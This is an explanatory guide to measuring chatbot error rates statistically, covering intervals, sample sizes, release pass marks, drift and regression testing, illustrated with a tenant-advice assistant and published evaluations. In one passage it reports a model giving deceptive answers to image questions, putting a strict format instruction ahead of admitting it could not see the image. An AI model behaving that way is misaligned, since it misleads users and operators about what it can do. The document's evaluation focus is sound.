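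Under the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.9, this model would answer the 300 questions in its top band, where its stated confidence is 96%. It would get 255 right and 45 wrong, and score 255 − (9 × 45) = −150. Testers can correct for this overconfidence by treating a stated 96% as 85% and checking the correction on new questions. No band then reaches 90%, so the assistant should pass every question that needs this level of certainty to a person.

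A model can be well calibrated and still give confidence scores that are useless for deciding which answers to trust. The invented model got 74.4% of its answers right overall, so if it had given every answer 74.4% confidence, its calibration error would have been zero. The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Giving every answer 74.4% confidence scores 0.190. The overconfident model scores 0.182 if every answer has its band's average confidence, which is slightly better because its confidence separates stronger answers from weaker ones.

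Some models state a confidence level that has little to do with how they behave, and many products never show one. In either case, testers can put the same questions to the model several times with different confidence thresholds in the instructions. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right, and it should abstain more often than at 0.5. If it attempts 480 of 500 questions at the lower threshold and 470 at the higher one, the instruction has little effect. The operator would then have to apply the threshold outside the model, for example by asking each question several times and withholding the answer when the responses conflict.

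## Sample size and the pass mark

The plan for the tenant-advice assistant allows major errors in at most 2% of answers. Suppose the assistant makes 12 major errors in 600 answers, which is exactly 2%. A different 600 questions might have produced 8 errors or 17, so the testers can't yet tell whether the assistant meets the standard. They first need to know how far the measured rate could be from the true rate, which is the rate over all the questions users might ask.

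### The precision of an error rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if testers repeated the test many times with new random questions, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The textbook formula, for an error rate p measured on n questions, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 12 errors in 600, this formula gives a 95% interval of 0.9% to 3.1%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it. The formula works well for tests with thousands of questions but makes the interval too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never errs.

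Their simulated models had accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The formula does worse at the low error rates that matter for a release. If the true rate is 1% and the test has 300 questions, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, because any test with no errors or one error gives an interval that ends below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

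[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), where z = 1.96

In the same example, the Wilson interval contains the true error rate about 97% of the time. For 12 errors in 600, the interval runs from 1.1% to 3.5%, so the assistant's true error rate could be well below or well above the pass mark.

When a model makes no errors in a test, testers can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on its true error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n. With no errors in 300 questions, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

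| Questions answered without an error | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each error raises the limit. On 300 questions, one error gives a limit of 1.6%, two give 2.1% and three give 2.6%.

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults but not to show that a serious error is rare. IMDA also states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but that many would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. Raising the chance to 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

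These formulas assume that each question is an independent draw. Ten questions about the same leaflet, or ten claims from the same answer, provide less information than ten unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for such groups on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error (the part of the textbook formula multiplied by 1.96) tripled. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so tripling it is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of them.

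The margin of error for a claim-level error rate can also be too narrow if testers treat claims from the same answer as independent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are wrong and each answer has ten claims. Treating the claims as independent gives a margin of ±0.3 percentage points. If the errors all fall in 20 answers that are wrong throughout, the correct margin is ±0.9 points. To calculate the correct margin, testers score each claim 1 if wrong and 0 if right, subtract the overall error rate from each score, and add up the results within each answer. They then square each answer's total, add the squares, take the square root, divide by the number of claims and multiply by 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also gives poor intervals when the test is small.

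### Comparing two models

Suppose the assistant's old version has a true error rate of 7% and the new one 5%. How many questions would it take to detect the improvement? The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally good models, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If each version answers its own random sample, the number of questions per version is:

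n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here the required sample size is 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 questions per version. With 600 questions per version, the power would be about 31%, so the testers would miss the improvement more than two times in three.

Testing both versions on the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The table shows invented results for 800 questions.

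| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 736 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 24 | 32 |

The old version got 7% wrong and the new one 5%. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains that if two versions are equally good, each disagreement between them is like a coin toss. The chance of the 32 disagreements here splitting at least as unevenly as 24 to 8 would then be 0.7%. A test that treated the two sets of answers as separate samples would give 9%, which most testers would not accept as evidence of a difference.

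The number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect. Rearranged, it becomes:

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of questions on which only one model is right) ÷ (difference in error rates)²

| Questions on which only one version is right | Questions needed to tell 5% from 7% |
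|---|---|
| 4% | about 790 |
| 6% | about 1,180 |
| 11.3% (unrelated errors) | about 2,220 |

Two versions of the same assistant will probably share many errors, so testers can expect pairing to reduce the sample size they need. A small trial will show by how much. Pairing doesn't help if the two versions' errors are unrelated.

*DRBENCHER* (2026) reports paired tests on 268 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1% right and Gemini Flash 18.4%. Equally good models would show a gap at least this large 24% of the time. GPT-5.2 got 10.6%, clearly worse than Opus. The test didn't establish a difference between Opus and Gemini with 268 questions, but the two may still differ in accuracy.

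### This set of questions, or questions like these

Testers also have to decide which questions their result should cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the exact questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is its accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the set. A release decision normally depends on generalized accuracy, because users will ask other questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough if the set is complete, for example if it covers every deadline in the tenancy law.

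The distinction determines how much testers gain by asking each question several times. For generalized accuracy, the squared standard error is:

(variation between questions + variation within questions ÷ runs per question) ÷ number of questions

Scores vary between questions because some are harder than others, and within a question because the model answers it differently on different runs. Only the variation within questions adds uncertainty to an estimate of accuracy on the benchmark's own fixed set of questions.

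Suppose two assistants each get 2% of 600 questions wrong. The first always misses the same 12, so testers learn nothing new by repeating the test. Its error rate on this set is exactly 2%, but its rate on similar questions could still be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.5%. The second has a 2% chance of an error on every question, so running the test five times is as informative as asking 3,000 separate questions. With 60 errors across the five runs, the interval narrows to between 1.6% and 2.6%.

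Most models are somewhere between these extremes. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the squared standard error by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs can still help a small test when answers vary a lot. In another of his examples, asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

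Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens) to get steadier answers. In one of his examples, this removes the variation within questions but triples the variation between them. It also means testing the model at a different setting from the one users get.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form:

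log(chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong one) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The statistical software fits this equation to every answer from every model at once. It treats the easiness values as random draws from a bell curve, which lets it estimate how much other questions of the same kind would vary. In an analysis of 22 models on three question sets, the researchers got much the same accuracy figures as with simple averaging, but often with narrower intervals. This method requires extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which testers have to check.

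The method also shows where the variation comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, they answered each question less consistently, and their scores varied less between questions. Repeating each question more times would therefore improve precision more for the fallacies set than for the tables set, where the main way to improve it is to add questions.

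### The release test as acceptance sampling

Factories have long faced a similar decision. They can't inspect every part in a batch, so they test a random sample of n parts and reject the batch if more than c are defective. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the method, which engineers call acceptance sampling. In a release test, n is the number of questions and c the number of errors allowed. If the true error rate is p, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 0 to c, of:

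[n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The table shows the chance that a model passes under four plans.

| Plan | True rate 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, at most 3 errors | 93% | 65% | 15% | 2% |
| 530 questions, at most 9 errors | over 99% | 96% | 38% | 4% |
| 600 questions, at most 12 errors | over 99% | 99% | 58% | 9% |
| 600 questions, at most 6 errors | 97% | 61% | 4% | 0.1% |

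Suppose an organisation considers a 1% error rate good and 3% unacceptable. A test with 300 questions and at most three errors allowed has a 35% chance of rejecting a good model and a 2% chance of accepting an unacceptable one. Engineers call the first the producer's risk, because the producer loses a sound product, and the second the consumer's risk. NIST gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for both, so this plan protects users well but rejects good models unusually often. Allowing more errors on the same 300 questions would lower the producer's risk but raise the consumer's risk. Reducing the producer's risk without giving up much protection for users takes more questions. With 530 questions and nine errors allowed, both risks are about 4%.

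The plan that allows 12 errors in 600 questions applies the tenant-advice assistant's 2% pass mark directly to the measured rate. A model whose true rate is exactly 2% passes 58% of the time. A larger test wouldn't settle such a case. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that when true quality is exactly at the threshold, the chance of acceptance approaches one half as the sample grows. A pass alone isn't strong evidence that the true rate is below 2%, because a model can pass with 12 errors, and the 95% upper limit is then 3.2%.

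A stricter rule requires the upper limit to be below the pass mark. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a customer-support assistant that passes only if the 95% upper limit on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5%. In 300 conversations, the assistant can have at most two such failures. For the tenant-advice assistant, requiring an upper limit below 2% would allow up to six major errors in 600 answers, and a model with a true rate of 1% would fail 39% of the time. Rejecting an acceptable model that often is a serious drawback, but it is probably justified when a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home. For milder errors, the measured rate and its interval may be enough.

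Retesting can undo this protection. A model with a 2% error rate has a 15% chance of passing the 300-question test once, but a 55% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with new questions. So the plan should allow a retest only after the team has changed something, and the report should include every failed attempt.

A planned second sample is different because its rules take both samples into account. For example, testers could ask 300 questions, pass the model if it makes at most one error and fail it if it makes eight or more. Otherwise, they would ask 300 more and pass the model if it makes at most ten errors across all 600. A model with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time, while a model with a rate of 3% would pass about 3% of the time. Testing the 3% model would take about 400 questions on average, because it would often fail on the first 300.

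These probabilities assume that the questions are a random sample of what users ask. Zhao separates acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use, from debug testing, which looks for faults to fix. In a study of IBM software that he cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. He calculates that fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. This is another reason to keep deliberately hard questions in a separate set.

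### Where the pass mark comes from

A pass mark should reflect how much harm the organisation will tolerate. For errors that could cause severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends "hard gates", limits that a model must meet whatever its overall score. For example, Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95% safe responses on its 1,600 prompts, so a model could give 80 unsafe responses and still meet the mark. But a single response that gave harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens would require investigation.

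The tenant-advice assistant has a hard gate that allows no major errors on legal deadlines. If the test has 250 questions about deadlines, a model that gets 0.5% of such questions wrong will still pass 29% of the time. The gate prevents the release of a model with a known major error, but it doesn't show that the model makes none. IMDA notes that an app that meets its own zero limits may still fail in rare cases.

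Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests setting the pass mark by comparison. If the assistant replaces work that people did, it should do at least as well as they did. This is a sensible standard, but few organisations know their own staff's error rate. The testers could measure it by having housing advisers answer some of the same questions and grading both sets of answers blind. Comparing the assistant with rival products is easier but provides weaker evidence, since all of them may be bad and published scores may come from different questions and graders. The assistant should also do no worse than its underlying model or its own previous version.

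A plan that requires a new version to be no worse than the old one should set the largest acceptable increase in the error rate. Suppose both versions answer the same 600 questions. The old version alone is wrong on 9, the new version alone on 12, and both on 3, so the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. McNemar's test shows no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 1-point decrease to a 2-point increase. If the plan allows an increase of at most 1 point, the testers haven't shown that the new version meets that limit. The plan should also set a maximum error rate, because five releases that each add half a point would together add 2.5 points.

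Before they see any results, testers should set both the pass mark and the minimum share of questions that the assistant must answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) gives an example in which a system answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 of them wrong. Its error rate of 0.5% meets a limit of 0.6% but not one of 0.2%, so anyone who picked the limit afterwards could choose whether the system passed. Even the pass at 0.6% is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.35% to 0.71%.

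### Many strata, many comparisons

Results for single strata are much less precise than the overall figure. In the earlier example with four strata, the model gave wrong answers to ten of the 100 second-language questions about deadlines, so the 95% interval for that stratum's error rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. Taking extra questions from small strata also makes the overall figure somewhat less precise. The weighted error rate of 2.8% has a margin of about ±1.6 points, compared with ±1.3 for a plain random sample of 600, because only 200 of the questions came from the stratum that makes up 80% of real use.

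Testing many strata also produces false alarms. If testers compare two equally good versions in 20 independent strata, using a 5% test in each, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each stratum is tested at 0.25%. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19 and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used Holm's method across 40 McNemar tests, 28 of which the researchers had specified in writing beforehand. Writing down the important comparisons in advance keeps their number small, and testers can still explore other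 results if they label them exploratory.

The right correction for testing several strata depends on the release rule. If the model must pass in every stratum, adding strata doesn't make it easier for a bad model to get through, so the standard in each one doesn't need to be stricter. But it does make a good model more likely to fail. A model with a 95% chance of passing in each of 20 strata has only a 36% chance of passing in all of them. This is a good reason to require a pass in only a few strata and use the rest to look for problems.

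Testers who try 20 models or settings and release whichever one passes are more likely to release a bad one, because each attempt is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by testing each of 20 candidates at one-twentieth of the allowed risk of passing a bad one. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, so a candidate with no errors in 300 questions has an upper limit of about 2% on its error rate instead of 1%.

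### What a published result must state

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. An interval covers only the uncertainty that its formula includes, which usually leaves out grader error and the choice of settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that adding questions, wordings or runs averages out chance variation, but not the effect of a particular temperature, model or scoring method.

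*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, compares archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3, 2026. The first copy listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which raised Sol's rate from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. The original figures were back by the next evening.

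OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), the software around it and the particular run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. That could be true, but a few points is a lot when the rate is 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items for its internal hallucination benchmark, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. If a rate of 4.2% came from 500 answers, the interval would run from 2.8% to 6.3%, and if it came from 5,000, from 3.7% to 4.8%. Both models' rates fell and rose together, so a change in some shared setting seems more likely than chance, but the published figures aren't enough to identify which setting.

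Other figures in the post show that a setting can change a score a lot. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. On the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use during the test) and 63% with the standard one.

According to a disclaimer in the post, scores are "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best of several results makes a model look better than it is, even if the settings make no difference. Suppose a model's true error rate is 4% at each of five effort levels, and testers measure each level on a different set of 500 questions. The lowest of the five measured error rates will average about 3%. A developer who wants to report the best setting should choose it on one set of questions and measure it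 on another.

The table lists what a published error rate needs to state.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | A later version may behave differently under the same name |
| Instructions, tools and harness | Search or a better harness can change the result more than a new model does |
| Reasoning effort and temperature, and whether users get the same | A result at maximum effort may not apply to the default setting |
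| Source, version and number of questions, by stratum | Readers need these to judge whom the result covers and how precise it is |
| Runs per question and how the testers combined them | The best of five runs is not the average of five |
| Unit, severity and treatment of abstentions | "4%" could refer to claims, answers or attempted questions |
| Grader version and measured accuracy | A new grader can change the rate when the model hasn't changed |
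| Interval and method of calculation | Without them, readers can't tell a real difference from chance |
| Pass mark, date it was set and earlier attempts | A pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first |

A developer that corrects a published figure should leave the old one visible and explain which of these settings changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that late changes are normal because settings are still shifting in the days before a launch, but that he would like companies to report what changed. An organisation choosing between models may find that explanation more useful than the new number, because it can then check whether its own users will get the corrected setting.

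## Repeating the tests over time

A model that passes its release test in January can fail the same test in June, even if its developer hasn't changed it, because some of its answers have gone out of date. A model has sustained accuracy if its error rate stays within the pass mark every time testers measure it over a stated period. Each time, testers must use questions that people are currently asking and reference answers that are currently correct.

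Drift means any change in measured accuracy over time. It has four causes, and in two of them the assistant may be as accurate as ever:

- The model or its settings changed. The provider released an update, or someone edited the instructions or replaced the search tool.
- The world changed, so an answer that used to be right is now wrong.
- The questions leaked or aged. A model does better on questions it has seen in training, and an old question set may no longer resemble what users ask.
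- The grader changed. A new grading model may flag claims that the old one passed.

Changes to the model can be hard to see from outside. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router program chose which model would answer each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, and smaller models took over once users reached their usage limit. Two testers could have put the same question to "GPT-5" on the same day and tested different models. Testers who call a dated version directly avoid this problem, but they test something slightly different from what ChatGPT users get.

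### Telling the causes apart

Testers can separate the causes later only if they prepared during the first test. They need to pin the model, which means recording its exact dated version and continuing to use that version for comparison. They also need to store every answer, date every reference answer, and include some control questions whose answers can't change, such as the year of an old court ruling.

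Suppose the tenant-advice assistant's error rate rises from 4% in January to 7% in June on the same questions. The testers can change one thing at a time and see how much of the rise each change explains.

| Answers | Reference answers | Grader | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in January | January | January | 4.0% |
| Stored in January | January | June | 5.0% |
| New, from January's version | June | June | 6.5% |
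| New, from June's version | June | June | 7.0% |

Only the grader differs between the first two rows, so it accounts for 1 point of the rise. Another 1.5 points come from changes in the world, either in the rules or in the pages the assistant's searches find. The new version of the assistant accounts for only half a point. A team that blamed the new version for the whole rise and went back to the old one would still have an error rate of 6.5%.

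The control questions check the third row. If January's version now gets more of them wrong, the search tool may have got worse, or the provider may have altered the model without changing its name. A change in the rules can't be the cause of the extra errors.

The testers can ask June's version new questions to find out whether the old ones have leaked or become outdated. If it gets 9% of the new questions wrong, the old set understates the assistant's error rate by 2 percentage points.

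Each of these differences has its own margin of error, so small ones may be due to chance. Providers retire old versions, which makes the comparison in the third row impossible. A pinned model from another provider is a partial substitute. If the pinned model also gets worse on the same questions at the same time, the new version is probably not the main cause of the decline.

### The 2023 dispute about GPT-4

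In July 2023, many users were complaining that GPT-4 had got worse, and a paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. The researchers asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. In their view, the model's default guess had changed, and neither version could do the task. They made a similar point about the paper's programming test, in which the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June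 version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply was right about the original test, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer would score about 50% on an even mixture of primes and composites, so the June version fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than the March version does.

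Both versions of GPT-4 were retired long ago, but testers can still make the same mistakes. If the right answer to every yes-or-no question in a set is "yes", a change in how often the model says "yes" will look like a change in what it knows. If the grader needs answers in a certain format, a change in the model's formatting will look like a loss of accuracy. Formatting changes can still cause problems for users, since a program that expects bare code will break when the model adds formatting marks. Testers should therefore record format failures, but separately from factual errors.

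### One model, two error rates

OpenAI has published two very different sets of error rates for the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. The August 2025 rates come from the GPT-5 system card. The December rates come from charts in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, as Lyubimova reported them for the website Aigazine.

| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
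| Wrong claims | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The claim-level error rate fell by three-quarters, while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. OpenAI described both tests in almost the same words. It also warned in both cards that figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. But the drop in the claim-level rate is much larger than a slight difference, and an improved model should not have made more major errors.

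In August the model made about 7.5 claims per answer, so 100 answers contained about 34 wrong claims, and about five of those answers had a major error. If answers still had 7.5 claims in December, 100 answers would contain only about eight wrong claims, but about seven answers would have a major error. Almost every error would have to be major, which is hard to believe. More likely, the new grader split answers into many more claims or judged severity differently, or the prompts had changed. OpenAI doesn't say which of these happened.

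So the fall from 4.5% to 1.1% isn't evidence that GPT-5 Thinking became more accurate. Comparisons within the December card are safer because the models presumably faced the same prompts and grader. By Lyubimova's figures, the share of wrong claims fell from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the share of answers with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. OpenAI's card describes this result as "on par with (or slightly better)", while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, with maximum reasoning effort and search, responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1.

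A developer that changes its method can keep the old results useful by scoring one model both ways at the same time.

### Full Fact's daily test

Most published tests measure a chatbot on a single occasion. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its new benchmark, in October 2026. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

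For this first report, Full Fact's staff annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

- Factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: the chatbot gives good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, or the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
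- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is worded differently.
- Civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole UK when the rule differed between its four nations. Sourcing was uneven, and a handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, including one case where a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

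Repeating a test daily can distinguish random variation from drift, which a single test can't do. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of getting a certain question wrong on any day. Over 70 days it will be wrong about 14 times and will switch between right and wrong about 22 times, though nothing about it has changed. Drift would instead produce right answers up to some date and mostly wrong ones afterwards. The chance that this chatbot will be wrong every day of a given week is about 1 in 78,000, so a week of wrong answers almost certainly means that something has changed.

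Repetition doesn't make up for the small number of questions, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for everything people in Britain ask. The single overall verdict on five criteria also can't be compared with the factual error rates in other studies, because an accurate answer can still fail on sourcing or balance.

Full Fact published the questions and its benchmark answers in an appendix. This lets anyone check the grading, but it also lets chatbots find the answers by searching. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year. If chatbots do better on these 22 questions in the next one, Full Fact will need some unpublished questions to show whether they have really improved.

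### The broadcasters' tests

Broadcasters have repeated their tests less often, but with more reviewers. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about current news, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They used seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and impartiality, and found significant problems in 51% of answers.

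The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger round with 22 broadcasters and published the results in October 2025. In *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, Sims reports that about 45% of answers had errors and that chatbots were becoming more accurate.

The drop from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of improvement. Questions about current news have to change between rounds, and the reviewers, countries and languages changed too. A separate chapter of the EBU and BBC report compares the two rounds of BBC research, which is fairer because the broadcaster stays the same. Even then, harder news stories in one round could hide or exaggerate a change in the chatbots. Reviewers could reduce the uncertainty by regrading some of the previous round's stored answers, without knowing which round each came from, and by repeating a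 few questions whose correct answers haven't changed.

### Regression tests

A regression is a loss of accuracy after a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its sources. To catch one before release, testers run the old and new versions on the same saved questions and review each question that only one version answers correctly. The set should include questions on the most dangerous topics and on every serious error the team has already fixed, because a later change can bring an old error back.

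A model's average can improve while its results on some prompts get much worse. In OpenAI's tests, the rate of deceptive responses in production traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But on questions about images that the testers had removed, the rate rose from 34% to 89% when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as only an integer, and from 34% to 54% when the format requirements were looser. OpenAI found that the model prioritized the format instruction over admitting that it couldn't see an image. This regression would matter far more than the average to an operator whose software requires bare numbers.

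Two tests can also give conflicting results about whether there was a regression. OpenAI measured fewer errors in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5.1, but the AA-Omniscience score fell from +2 to −4, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the release. Both results may well be right, because OpenAI's test used ChatGPT queries with search, while models answer AA-Omniscience from memory. Which result matters depends on whether the assistant will have search.

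Random variation produces false regressions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 500 questions right, and testers run the set twice without changing anything. About 45 questions will go from right to wrong, and about 45 from wrong to right. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore recommends running each task several times. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models acting as agents, and found that the same agent often got different results under identical conditions. If the old version passes a question in all five runs and the new version fails it in all five, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

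The Princeton researchers also point out that two models with the same accuracy can need different treatment. If a model always fails the same few tasks, its developer can fix those failures or route the tasks elsewhere, but this isn't possible when the model fails different tasks on every run.

### Leaked questions and blind tests

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, and the score no longer predicts how it will do on other questions. Published questions are the obvious source, but private ones can leak too, because every test of a hosted model sends the questions to the provider's computers. Testers therefore need a contract or a setting that stops the provider from training on them.

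A team can also contaminate its own test set even if the questions never leak. If developers study every failure and adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes, they tune it to those questions, and the set can no longer measure how accurate the assistant is on other questions.

Testers can detect contamination by comparing the model's error rates on old questions and on new ones of the same kind. If it gets 2% of the old set and 6% of the new set wrong, the old set may have leaked into the training data, or the new questions may be harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before the old set was published can help distinguish between these explanations. If the older model has the same error rate on both sets, leakage is the better explanation.

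Replacing all the questions at once would prevent comparison with earlier results. It is better to replace, say, a quarter of the set every three months, and to test the same model once on both the outgoing and incoming questions. If the model gets 4% of the outgoing questions wrong and 5% of the incoming ones, a small rise in the next error rate may reflect the new questions rather than a decline in the assistant.

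NIST has started a programme that withholds the test data from model developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency announced the programme, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on July 27, 2026. Researchers can contribute datasets and get back a comparison of leading models on them. Developers can submit models and see how they compare with competitors' models. Taking part is voluntary. NIST plans four phases, starting with a limited number of outside models and tasks.

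AITE can't yet measure how often a chatbot makes factual errors. It starts with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and will add language tasks later. NIST warns against assuming that results on the first few datasets predict performance in other uses.

Blind data also has a drawback, because outsiders can't look for faulty questions. Researchers found many of the wrong reference answers in SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published the set. The Princeton researchers add that a wrong reference answer especially distorts tests of confidence, since a model that is confident and right will look overconfident. An organisation with secret questions should therefore hire an independent auditor to check them. It should also limit how often a developer can submit new versions, because a developer who sees enough scores can work out which changes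 raise them without reading the questions.

### Control charts

Weekly results go up and down by chance, so testers need a rule for when to investigate. Factories use a control chart, which plots each result against limits set three standard errors from the usual rate. Suppose the assistant's usual error rate is 4% and testers put 400 fresh questions to it every week. The upper limit is:

4% + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) = 4% + 2.9% = 6.9%

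The chart signals when at least 28 of the 400 answers are wrong. If nothing has changed, that happens about once every five and a half years, so a signal is worth taking seriously.

The chart is slow to detect moderate changes. If the true error rate rises to 6%, 50% more users get wrong answers, but each week has only a 23% chance of producing 28 or more errors. The chart takes between four and five weeks on average to detect the rise, and there is a 13% chance that it still won't have done so after eight.

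A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. With a usual rate of 16 errors a week and a rise to 24 as the change worth catching, testers use the midpoint, 20:

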